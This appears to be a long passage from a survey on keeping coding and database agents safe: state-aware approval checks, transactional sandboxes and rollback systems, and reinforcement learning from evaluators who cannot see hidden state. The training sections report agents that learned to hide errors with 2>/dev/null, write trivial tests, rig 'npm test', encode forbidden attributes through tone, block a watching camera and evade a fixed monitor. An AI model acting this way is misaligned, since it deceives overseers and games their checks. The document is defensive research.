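*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the reasons for a decision instead of the version of the data. In its example, an agent proposes an £80 refund when the limit is £100. Lowering the limit to either £90 or £50 would produce a new version, but only the £50 limit would rule out the refund.

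The researchers compared the two approaches in 210,000 simulated runs. In 84,000 of these, a change left the action valid. The check that reacted to any new version made the agent plan again in all 84,000, while checking the reasons did so in none. Neither approach allowed an invalid action. The runs repeat only 15 situations, and the researchers wrote the conditions for these themselves, so the result shows what is possible when someone has listed every relevant condition.

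Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested what happens when the list of conditions is incomplete. They set up 16 operations in PostgreSQL, such as deleting a file that nothing refers to, and changed the data just before each write. With no check, 45.5% of the writes were harmful. All three checks below prevented every harmful write that the listed conditions covered. The team then added five dangers that the conditions did not cover.

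| What the check compares | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Unlisted dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| A change counter for the whole test system | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| The version of the affected row | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| The listed conditions | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The 80% figure depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose. The two dangers that every check missed came from changes to other tables, which affected neither the row's version nor the counter.

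For the draft orders, a fingerprint of the whole `orders` table would change with every sale, so on a busy day no approval would last long enough to use. A fingerprint of the 12 matching rows would not change with each sale but would detect the import. However, it would not detect a new payment record in another table that refers to one of the 12 orders, and the `DELETE` might remove that record too.

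A harness can find part of the relevant state by recording what an action reads and overwrites, as FlowBook does for notebook cells. It should also record the facts the reviewer relied on, which the action may never read. For example, a reviewer may have approved `rm -rf build` because version control had a copy of the folder, but the command doesn't check for one.

The harness should keep the fingerprint itself. When Zheng and colleagues used the version number the agent supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to harmful writes, because some models wrote down a wrong number that happened to match the changed row. When they used the number the harness had recorded, no decisions led to harmful writes.

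The explanation an agent receives after a mismatch also affects what it does next. The agents retried the same unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, compared with 1.6% when they learned which condition had failed and its current value.

### Checking and writing in one step

Comparing fingerprints immediately before execution shortens the gap between check and use but doesn't close it. Zheng and colleagues tested a program that checked the conditions and then wrote to the database in a separate step. When they forced a change between the two steps, 45.5% of the writes were harmful, the same as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% were harmful, so the remaining risk may be small in practice.

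A database can close the gap by checking the condition in the same statement that writes the change, if the condition concerns only the row being changed. This is not enough for conditions on other tables. In one test, one program added a reference to a file while another tried to delete the file. The delete statement checked for references, but the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials because the new reference was not yet visible to it. When both programs had to lock the file's row before checking, none of the 100 deletions went ahead.

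`rm -rf build` can't check whether the folder has changed since the command was approved, so the harness has to keep other programs out of the folder or run the command on a separate copy.

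## Transactional environments and the effects they cannot undo

An agent that works on a separate copy of the files can run `rm -rf build` without approval, because the original folder doesn't change. The harness can keep this copy for a whole session instead of a single command. The reviewer then decides whether to keep the accumulated changes, instead of whether each input may run.

In the web shop, the agent deletes the deployment scripts in `packages/deploy/build` from its copy and keeps working. At the end, the harness lists every difference between the copy and the original, including the three deleted scripts. As with Caper's report on a single command, the reviewer can judge that list without knowing which folder the shell was in.

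A transactional environment holds changes apart until someone commits or discards them. This works only for changes the environment can hold. It can hold a file deletion until the reviewer decides, but nobody can take back an email that has reached a customer.

### Transactions in databases and operating systems

The idea comes from databases, where a transaction has four properties, called ACID. It is atomic, so either all of its changes happen or none do, even if the computer crashes halfway. It is consistent, so it leaves the data in a good state if it commits. It is isolated from other transactions running at the same time, and it is durable, so committed changes survive a crash. According to *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), a database that writes uncommitted changes to disk also needs an undo log, a record it can use to reverse them.

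In 2009, Porter and colleagues brought transactions to the operating system with TxOS. A program marks the start and end of a transaction with two calls, `sys_xbegin` and `sys_xend`, according to *Aegis OS* (2026), which adapts the idea for coding agents. An installer could replace twenty files in one transaction, and if it failed on the twelfth, all twenty would stay as they were.

This doesn't suit agents directly, because the commands they run, such as `rm` and `make`, contain no calls that start or end a transaction. A session may also last for hours, and the agent may want to undo one command without losing the rest. The environment therefore has to decide where each transaction starts and ends.

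### How YoloFS holds an agent's changes

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built alongside their study of 290 reports, is a layer on top of the computer's ordinary file system. The agent's commands reach every file through this layer, so neither `rm` nor a Python script that calls `os.remove` can bypass it. The layer also covers files that version control misses, so it would list the deployment scripts as deleted even though `git` ignores every folder named `build`.

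YoloFS stores new and changed files in a separate area. It also keeps a map from each path to the file that the agent should see there, and a journal of every change to the map. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to the separate area and points the path to the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as empty and keeps the original.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with six operations on a folder `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

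| Operation | Change to the map |
|---|---|
| Open `a/x` and empty it | `a/x` points to a new, empty file in the separate area |
| Write text to `a/x` | None, because the text goes into the new file |
| Delete `a/y` | `a/y` is empty |
| Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` points to the new file, and `a/x` is empty |
| Create the folder `c` | `c` points to a new folder in the separate area |
| Rename `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` points to the original folder `a`, and `a` is empty |

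The agent now sees two files, `c/b/y` and `c/b/z`, while the disk still holds the original folder with all three files. For the review, YoloFS works out the net result, which is that `a` has become `c/b`, `x` is gone and `y` has changed. The user can commit these changes, discard them or leave them for later, but the agent cannot commit or discard them.

After each command, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to any marker, and YoloFS then rebuilds the map as it was at that point. YoloFS keeps the abandoned steps in the journal, so the agent can go back to them if returning was a mistake and the user can see what went wrong.

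Rollback cannot undo a program's reading of a secret. YoloFS therefore has rules for each path, which can allow access, deny it, permit only reading, or make the program wait while the user decides. If a malicious package tries to read the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) during a build, the user sees the path, the operation and the program's name. The user's answer can become a rule for that path that applies to any later command.

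By default, YoloFS prompts the user about files outside the project but not those inside it. The script in Caper's test that read the passwords in the project's `.env` file would therefore have done so under YoloFS without a prompt, unless the user had added a rule. YoloFS doesn't hold back network traffic, so the script could then have sent the passwords over the network.

### Eight corrections in eleven tasks

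Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command does hidden damage. In one, a lint command, which should only check code for errors, deletes source files. The agent received no instruction to look for damage. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. In the remaining project, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it.

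With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage in 8 tasks and restored the earlier state. When the lint command deleted two files, the agent reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool. In the other 3 tasks, it saw the changes but took them for part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, an installer replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and a program meant to fix the configuration reset it.

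The original files were still on disk in all three cases, so a user could have rejected the changes. But the test involved no users, and a user who had asked for a deployment might have accepted the deletion for the same reason the agent did. The test had only 11 tasks, so the 95% interval for the share the agent corrects is wide, from about 43% to 90%. In Wu and colleagues' larger test, the agent undid something in about 65% of the dangerous tasks.

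A second test measured how often YoloFS interrupts the user. On 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation such as copying or deleting, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4.

Codex also averaged 0.4 prompts and completed every task, because its sandbox allows changes inside the project without asking. YoloFS's advantage over Codex is therefore that it lets the user reject such changes afterward. The prompt count leaves out the final review, so the test doesn't show how much of the user's time YoloFS saves overall.

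### Restoring programs and databases

YoloFS restores only files, so if an agent calibrates the readings in `df` twice, going back to an earlier marker leaves the wrong values in the Python session.

Kishu, a research system for notebooks, saves checkpoints of a Jupyter session's Python variables and can restore an earlier one. It groups variables that share an object, so after restoring a checkpoint, `backup` and `orders` are still two names for one list.

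In a database, an agent can set a savepoint inside an open transaction. After `SAVEPOINT before_cleanup`, `ROLLBACK TO before_cleanup` undoes the later statements and keeps the earlier ones. This works only until the transaction ends. Until then, PostgreSQL locks the changed rows, so a checkout program that needs to update one of them has to wait. If a reviewer takes twenty minutes to approve the `COMMIT`, some customers may be unable to pay. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* says transactions rarely span organizations for a similar reason, because few organizations would let another's unfinished work keep their data locked.

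A database branch avoids the wait by giving the agent its own version of the data. Neon offers branches for PostgreSQL, and Dolt is a database with branches and merges like those in `git`. The agent can work on a branch for hours without blocking anyone, but the live database will have new orders by then, so someone has to combine the two versions.

In *PLANARIAN*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that saves files, running programs and database changes together. To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for unfinished tool calls, freezes the programs in the agent's container, saves their memory and files, and records the agent's latest database request. The memory includes the variables of any Python session in the container, so restoring a snapshot also returns `df` to its earlier values.

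Most databases can't return to a chosen moment on request, so Planarian places a proxy between the agent and the database. When the agent submits `DELETE FROM orders`, the proxy copies the rows, runs the statement and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. To go back, the proxy reverses the agent's statements, starting with the latest. It refuses statements it can't reverse.

Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent works on, which is rarely true of a live shop. Suppose the agent edits an order and the customer then corrects the delivery address. If the proxy undoes the agent's edit by restoring the old row, it also erases the customer's correction. To reverse a `DELETE` on `orders` completely, the proxy would also need to save the order items that the database automatically deletes with the order.

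Snapshots after every action are practical only if they are fast. Planarian saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, mostly while the harness waits for the model's next reply. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded sessions to compare Planarian with saving the container's full state each time.

| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
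| 16 build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks | 3% | Not tested |

The figure for database tasks includes undoing the agent's changes in both the container and the database, so speed is a smaller obstacle than coverage. Most of the mechanisms restore only one kind of state.

| Mechanism | Files | Program memory | Database rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | All files the agent can reach | No | Only if the database is a local file |
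| Kishu | No | Variables in a Jupyter session | No |
| Savepoint | No | No | Changes since the savepoint, until the transaction ends |
| Database branch | No | No | Changes on the branch |
| Planarian | All files in the container | Yes | Changes that its proxy can reverse |

### When only part of the state goes back

Restoring one kind of state and not another can create a combination that never existed. In Guo and colleagues' example, an agent corrects records in a database and saves a report of the corrections in a file. If the user then restores only the files, the report disappears but the corrections remain. The next agent to read the folder would see no sign of them and might apply them again.

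The agent's conversation also has to match the restored state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the conversation and the workspace files each time the harness calls the model. When the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point to return to and write itself a note about what went wrong. The team tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, switching off one part at a time.

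| What goes back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the agent carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation, with a note | 87.8% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Conversation only, with a note | 43.9% |
| Files and conversation, without a note | 51.2% |

Rolling back only the conversation was worse than not rolling back at all. The workspace still contained the results of commands that the agent could no longer see, so the rollback created hidden state. A reviewer who relied on the shortened conversation would not see those commands either.

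One task shows why agents can't always repair damage by hand. It included six deliberately broken image files that had to stay unchanged. An agent ran a program with the wrong setting and replaced the files with valid images. Without AgentRewind, the agent later made new broken files, but their contents differed from the originals, so the task failed. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, then returned to the point before it and ran the program with the right setting.

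However, AgentRewind doesn't restore everything in the workspace. It leaves the contents of `.git` and files such as `.env` as they are, and it deletes caches and build folders without saving them, presumably because programs can regenerate them. If it made the agent's mistake and treated `packages/deploy/build` as a build folder, returning to an earlier point would delete the colleague's scripts.

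Zhuang and colleagues also tried per-action review on these tasks, using a small model with 4 billion parameters to block any action it judged unsafe. GPT-5.4 then completed 34.1% of the tasks, about half as many as with no review, while the weaker GPT-5.4 mini did about equally well with and without it. The test shows that needless blocks can prevent a lot of work, but it is weak evidence about better reviewers because this one was so small and the test measured completed work rather than harm.

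An environment can also discard failed steps automatically. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) divides a data-analysis task into units in which the agent explores the data, runs code and has the result checked. If the check fails, the system drops the unit's file changes and removes the attempt from the agent's memory before trying again. On one group of tasks, the average score was 90.0 when failed steps were isolated this way and 78.3 when they could affect later ones. Scores on these tasks varied considerably between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The check looks for poorly supported analysis, not harm to the user's files.

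Research on recovery is still rare. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep state between sessions and found some form of rollback in only 27. They also warn that attackers can target the recovery mechanism.

### Messages, payments and leaked secrets

Suppose the agent in the web shop refunds 12 customers and emails each of them. Restoring the files and the order database won't recover the money or unsend the emails. An environment can deal with such effects in three ways.

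A transactional environment can queue the agent's emails until commit, so the reviewer can read them along with the other changes. This works if the agent doesn't need a reply. But if each email quotes a reference number that the payment company issues with the refund, the agent can't finish the emails while the refunds are held.

A transactional environment can prompt the reviewer before each effect it cannot undo, as YoloFS does with reads outside the project. This is still per-action review, so the reviewer still needs to see the relevant state. For example, a reviewer who approves a refund has to know whether the customer has already received one. But the reviewer gets far fewer prompts if the environment holds back all other effects.

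The remaining option is to let the action happen and compensate for it afterwards. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method in 1987 under the name "sagas". They split a long job into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each a complete transaction, and give each step a compensating action C. If the job stops after step j, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

For a travel booking, C₁ might cancel the flight that T₁ reserved. Planarian's proxy does the same with database statements.

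Compensation doesn't always restore the earlier situation. The airline may keep a fee after a cancellation. A second email can correct the first, but the customer has still read the first. If a password leaks, the user can replace it but can't erase what someone copied in the meantime.

Going back can also lead the agent to repeat an effect. If it returns to a point before it sent the refunds, its conversation no longer includes them, and it may send them again. AgentRewind restores the results of actions before the chosen point from a log, so it doesn't repeat them. For later actions, the agent depends on its own note to know what it has already done outside the workspace. Planarian leaves the conversation intact and adds a message that the environment has gone back, so the agent still has a record of its actions but has to work out which effects remain.

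### How Cordon commits a task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods in a system for agents that use many tools. One example in the paper is an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a password-like key, summarizes them, writes a note on how to fix the problem and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they may send the key to everyone in the channel.

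Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction:

1. While the agent works, Cordon applies file changes to a separate copy and puts the Slack message in an outbox. It also records which results came from which sources.
2. When the task is ready, it checks the changes, the waiting messages and their sources together. Its rules forbid, for example, sending anything derived from a secret to a destination that the user hasn't authorized.
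3. If the check passes, Cordon copies the file changes to the real workspace and releases the message. Otherwise it discards both. It can also ask a person to approve a particular message.
4. Once the message has gone, Cordon can't retract it. It keeps a record of the recipient, the sources and the delivery status for whoever has to put things right.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for a commit as

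commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

T is the transaction, W and D are the files it has written and deleted, and E is the waiting messages and other outside effects. Cₜ is the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy at commit time t. Cordon therefore applies the rules in force when the changes take effect, rather than when the agent prepared them.

A crash during the commit can leave Cordon unable to determine whether Slack received the message. Sending it again could give the team a duplicate, so Cordon resends only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the case for a person to resolve.

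The team tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each ended in a violation, such as a helper command that quietly changed the user's SSH settings. Without protection, all 45 violations took effect. Cordon stopped all of them, while simplified versions of existing defenses stopped 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26.

That result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address. One of its rules limits how many files a task may delete. That rule would probably catch `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` after the restart, which deletes thousands of files instead of two, but probably not `rm -rf build` in `packages/deploy`, which deletes three.

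It is also unclear how many harmless tasks Cordon blocks. On samples from two standard benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it. But the team doesn't report how often Cordon stopped a harmless action or asked for approval during those tasks, and the 45 workflows had no harmless versions for comparison. The rule about secrets could cause needless blocks, since a summary that leaves out the key still comes from a log that contained it.

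The evidence on undoing file changes is more direct. Chen and colleagues ran five prepared failures three times each, then tried to restore the workspace and continue the task.

| Method | Differences left (median) | Tasks that could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| `git restore` | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` and `git clean` | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two `git` commands left new untracked files behind. Adding `git clean` removed those files but didn't restore changed file permissions, and those permissions caused the last three failures. `git clean` can also delete untracked files that a colleague made before the session began.

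All of this depends on the agent's actions going through Cordon. Cordon blocks network access for commands by default, but if the operator allowed `terraform destroy` to connect, Amazon would delete the database at once. Discarding the transaction would then restore only the files on the laptop. To hold the deletion in the outbox, Cordon would need a tool that described it as an outside effect.

### Reviewing a whole session at commit

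Holding changes until the end of a session replaces many small decisions with one large one. *Aegis OS* removes approval prompts during the session, on the grounds that actions in its sandbox are reversible. The quality of the final review then matters much more, but none of these projects tested how well people do it.

The list of changes can be too long for anyone to read. In one of Zhong and colleagues' speed tests, which set up and built the Linux kernel, YoloFS took only 3.5 seconds to commit changes to more than 100,000 files. Most of the entries would be compiler output, and a reviewer could easily overlook three deleted scripts among them. A harness could group the files that a compiler generated and put deletions of older files at the top, but it would need a lineage record like the one behind the ledger.

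A long list of changes is also harder to reject. If the agent has worked for three hours and one change is wrong, discarding the session loses everything else. Taking a snapshot after each command helps, because the agent can go back to the one before the mistake. But any good work after that point may depend on the bad change, so the agent has to redo it or copy it over carefully.

Harm is harder to spot when it fits the request. In the three tasks that Claude Code failed to correct, the list would have accurately shown the deleted source folder and the new settings. To reject these changes, the user would have needed to know that this project's deployment shouldn't delete its source, or that the old settings mattered.

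Other people may also change the same files before the commit. Suppose the agent edits its copy of `checkout.js` at 2:00, a colleague fixes a bug in the original at 2:30, and the user commits at 3:00. Zhong and colleagues say a commit replaces the original with the agent's version, which would remove the colleague's fix. They leave conflicts between sessions to other systems.

The harness could refuse the commit whenever an original has changed, as databases do under optimistic concurrency control, but the agent might have to repeat hours of work. *Aegis OS* instead uses a three-way merge, which compares the agent's version and the current version with the file they both started from. The merge keeps both changes if the agent and the colleague edited different parts of the file, but someone has to choose between the changes if they edited the same lines.

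A merge without conflicts can still break the program. Suppose the agent renames a function from `total` to `order_total` everywhere it appears, while the colleague adds a new call to `total` in another file. The two sets of changes don't overlap, so the merge succeeds, but the new call refers to a function that no longer exists. The agent's tests passed in its own copy, and the list of its changes contains no error. To catch the problem, the harness has to rerun the tests on the merged files before making them permanent.

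## Training an agent on verdicts that ignore state

A developer can also use verdicts to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what a model did and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If the scores come from a reviewer who can't see the state, training favors actions that look acceptable to that reviewer. Effects the reviewer can't see don't affect the score, so training doesn't discourage hidden damage.

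When a reviewer wrongly allows `rm -rf build`, the command deletes some files once. An agent trained on that verdict becomes more likely to submit the command in later sessions, including ones that nobody reviews.

### Two ways to clear a build folder

Suppose the user of the web shop wants a clean compile, which is worth 10 points. In one session in ten, a colleague has put hand-written scripts in `shop/build`, and losing them subtracts 200 points. The agent can delete the folder at once, or it can list the folder first, which subtracts 1 point for the time taken. If it finds the scripts, it stops to ask, and the user gets no compile.

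The evaluator sees the commands and whether the compile finished, and assumes that the folder holds only compiler output.

| | Delete at once | List the folder first |
|---|---|---|
| Visible score | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| True value | 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |

If the agent deletes at once with probability p, a basic training method changes its preference for doing so in proportion to

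p(1 − p) × (score for deleting at once − score for listing first).

Deleting at once earns 2 points more than looking first under the visible scores, so the agent learns to delete at once. If it were trained on the true values, it would learn to look first, because deleting at once is then 18 points worse. The visible difference would still be +2 if the scripts were worth 2,000 points.

An evaluator who knew that one folder in ten holds scripts could work out that immediate deletion scores −10 on average without seeing any folder. The ranking goes wrong because the evaluator can't see the state and is also mistaken about what it usually is.

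### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The theory behind this example comes from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of runs, and a program infers from their choices how much each run is worth. Earlier analyses assumed that the evaluators see everything. This paper assumes that the agent sees the full state but the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log. Similarly, ChatGPT users can rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it.

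Let G(x) be the true value of a run x, and o(x) what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator forms a belief B(x′ | o(x)), the probability that the run was really x′. The run then appears to be worth

G_obs(x) = Σ B(x′ | o(x)) · G(x′),

where the sum covers every possible run x′. If each run always produces the same observations, standard RLHF with unlimited data trains the agent to maximize the average of G_obs, which measures how good its runs look.

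Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the agent's behavior with the truly best behavior. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the agent's runs by more on average, and the runs look better. Deleting the build folder at once is an example, because the evaluator overestimates it by 200 in one session in ten, or 20 on average. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the runs by less, but their true value is lower because the agent spends effort making a good impression. The researchers compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

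The paper proves that if RLHF settles on behavior that is not truly best, and the truly best behavior does not look best to the evaluator, the learned behavior must show at least one of these faults.

Their main example is an agent that installs Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only the log, and the agent can discard error messages by adding `2>/dev/null` to the CUDA command. A successful installation looks the same either way, but a failed one leaves no trace in the log. Unless the evaluator is suspicious enough of a log with no output, the agent learns to hide errors.

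In a second example, a successful installation of NumPy, a Python library, prints nothing by default. If an evaluator takes the silence to mean that the agent skipped the step, the agent learns to add `--verbose`, which fills the log with unwanted text. Making evaluators more suspicious therefore discourages the first fault but encourages the second.

### When feedback can reveal the true reward

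If the developer knows what the evaluator believes after each log, a program can take those beliefs into account. This is enough to recover the true values in some tasks but not in others.

In the CUDA example, let x be the value of a successful installation with normal logging and y the value of one with errors hidden. Both produce the same log. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the agent can learn only their average, (x + y)/2, however much of this feedback it gets. An average of 6 fits x = y = 6, but it also fits x = 0 and y = 12, and an agent that learned the second pair of values would hide errors.

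In general, two candidate value functions are indistinguishable if the evaluator expects their difference to be zero after every possible log. Lang and colleagues write the condition for recovery as

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

ker B contains the differences that the evaluator's beliefs average out to zero, and im Γ contains the value functions that are sums of rewards for individual states. If zero is the only element in both sets, the feedback determines the true values up to a constant, and the constant doesn't affect which behavior is best. The NumPy example meets this condition. In that case, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

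The researchers tested this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF found the best behavior in none of them, while the method that modeled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that version left the true values ambiguous. The examples were small mathematical models of a terminal, with no language model or real shell.

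Specifying a person's beliefs about every possible run is unrealistic. A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), instead describes what a person believes about a few features of a run. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows about this mistake, training can credit the good score to grasping rather than to placing the hand in front of the ball.

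Lang and Forré prove that this recovers the true values if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations cover the combinations of features that can occur. Hidden state can easily violate that condition. If no log makes the evaluator think about lost scripts, the feedback can't reveal how bad losing them is. Lang and Forré suggest using large general-purpose models to approximate people's beliefs, but have not tested this.

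### MONA rewards one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. An agent can therefore learn to prepare something in one step that earns an undeserved reward in another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that incentive. In state s, their method trains the agent to choose the action a that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

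The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval from an overseer, a person or program that predicts how useful the action will be later. Later rewards don't count, so the agent learns long plans only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

The team at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks:

- **Tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so bad code passed. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its code did better on tests that the researchers had held back.
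- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the new text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to smuggle it in through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it didn't.
- **A camera in a grid world.** A simple agent could earn a reward twice by blocking the camera that watched it. Ordinary training taught it to do so and MONA did not.

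MONA could help with state that an agent creates for its own benefit. Suppose the agent rewrites the `test` entry in `package.json` so that `npm test` always passes. Ordinary training would reward the edit when the tests later pass. With MONA, the reward for the edit depends only on the overseer's judgment of it.

The method would not prevent the deletion in the wrong folder, which takes a single step. The approval r_A(s, a) depends on the state s, so the method assumes that the overseer knows the state well enough to judge the action. An overseer who doesn't know that the shell is in `packages/deploy` approves `rm -rf build`. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but smaller steps don't help an overseer who doesn't know the current directory.

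The overseer also must not base approval on how the task turned out. When the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task, the agent again learned to encode nationality. A report on the effects of a single command might still be compatible with MONA, because the immediate reward can reflect a step's own result, but a report on the whole session would bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

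Good enough foresight may be hard to provide. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the camera task with a trained one. In the best version, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, while the original experiment used about a million, so the agent may simply have needed more training. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

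### Giving the evaluator the state

The most direct fix is to show the evaluator the state that the score should depend on. In the build-folder example, deleting immediately would then score −10 on average, and training would favor looking before deleting.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related fix on three small language models that answered questions by searching. They also had a forbidden tool that gave them the answers. Before training, they used it for less than 1% of questions. After training on results alone, all three used it for almost every question.

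The researchers then trained these models with a monitor that read the full record, including tool calls. When the monitor stayed the same throughout training, forbidden use was still between 25% and 97%, depending on the model. Li and colleagues explain that when one evasive answer gets past a fixed monitor, training reinforces it until it dominates. When they trained the monitor alongside the agent, forbidden use fell to zero, and the models answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the tool.

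This method requires training a second model and using a third to check the violations it reports. The checking is necessary, because forbidden use returned to nearly 100% when the researchers stopped verifying that the monitor's quotations appeared in the record.

Each use of the forbidden tool in this test was a visible call in the record, but a shell transcript often omits the evidence an evaluator needs. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reran the commands from recorded shell sessions in fresh containers, in order to restart agents from the middle of those sessions. Only 219 of 640 sessions (34%) gave exactly the same outputs. Some of the others may have differed only in a date or a random number, but an evaluator with just the transcript couldn't be sure which state the agent had been in.

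*RLHS*, a 2025 proposal, shows the evaluator a simulation of what happens after the agent acts. Farquhar and colleagues warn that feedback based on later outcomes can reward schemes that take several steps, a risk that MONA's loan experiment exposed.

### Scoring the final state with a checker

A program can score the state directly, without a reviewer. In *StateForge*, Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to update Alice's address but updates Bob's instead. Every tool call succeeds, so a check for errors finds nothing wrong. A checklist that mentions only Alice would also pass an agent that updates both addresses.

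StateForge compares the changes the agent made with a target set of changes and calculates

reward = correct changes / (target changes + unintended changes),

where a larger unintended change, such as deleting a whole group of records, counts for more. Updating only Alice scores 1, updating both scores 1/2, and updating only Bob scores 0. Training with this reward raised a small model's average success on simulated customer-service tasks from 85.3% to 91.2%. The benchmark measures completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much unintended damage the training prevented.

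The formula counts changes without weighing how bad they are. Suppose the agent should delete two compiler files from a folder that also holds three hand-written scripts. An agent that deletes everything scores 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, but one that stops to ask scores 0. To teach the agent to stop, the developer would have to penalize lost work much more heavily or make asking an acceptable outcome.

A checker also tests only the state that its developers modeled, and only at the end. It would miss an agent that sent a password to a stranger without changing any record. Fei and colleagues caution that reaching the target state doesn't show that an action was authorized or safe.

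Checkers can also reject good work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks with automatic tests, and found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two other benchmarks. Two projects that build practice environments combine the final state with other evidence. *EnvFactory* (2026) also compares the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence, and *Agent World Model* (2026) has a language model interpret the database changes because its artificial environments sometimes fail.

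More scores from the same flawed checker don't expose its errors. Suppose training raises the share of answers the checker accepts from 60% to 90%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. The reward goes up, but accepted answers that are correct fall from 54% to 45% of all answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record looks the same whichever accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor can detect the problem from that record alone. Checking whether a sample of accepted answers is actually correct can reveal it. In their experiments, these checks reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

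Tian and colleagues trained an agent in real shells, rewarding it only if the final tests passed and a model that read its next five steps judged that it had avoided a particular mistake, such as making false claims about tests. This reduced the measured mistakes by 43% to 57% on average. The study is the closest evidence from shell agents, but it doesn't measure damage that depends on hidden state. Nobody appears to have trained a shell or database agent on verdicts from a reviewer who couldn't see the state and then counted the damage, so the size of the problem in such agents is unknown.

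### Marking unseen outcomes as unknown

When neither an evaluator nor a checker can see an outcome, the developer can record it as unknown instead of giving it a normal score. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study agents that sometimes receive ⊥, meaning "unobserved", in place of a reward. If an agent can never observe one of the rewards, no method can guarantee that it learns the best behavior. Their algorithm first tries to observe every reward it can, then assumes the worst about the rest.

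In their illustration, one path leads to gold bars and another to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see what the second path brings. It learns to take the gold, even if the second path always led to the treasure. In the build folder example, the worst case for deleting immediately is 10 − 200 = −190, so the agent learns to list the folder's contents first. If it couldn't look, it would learn never to delete the folder, though nine deletions in ten are harmless.

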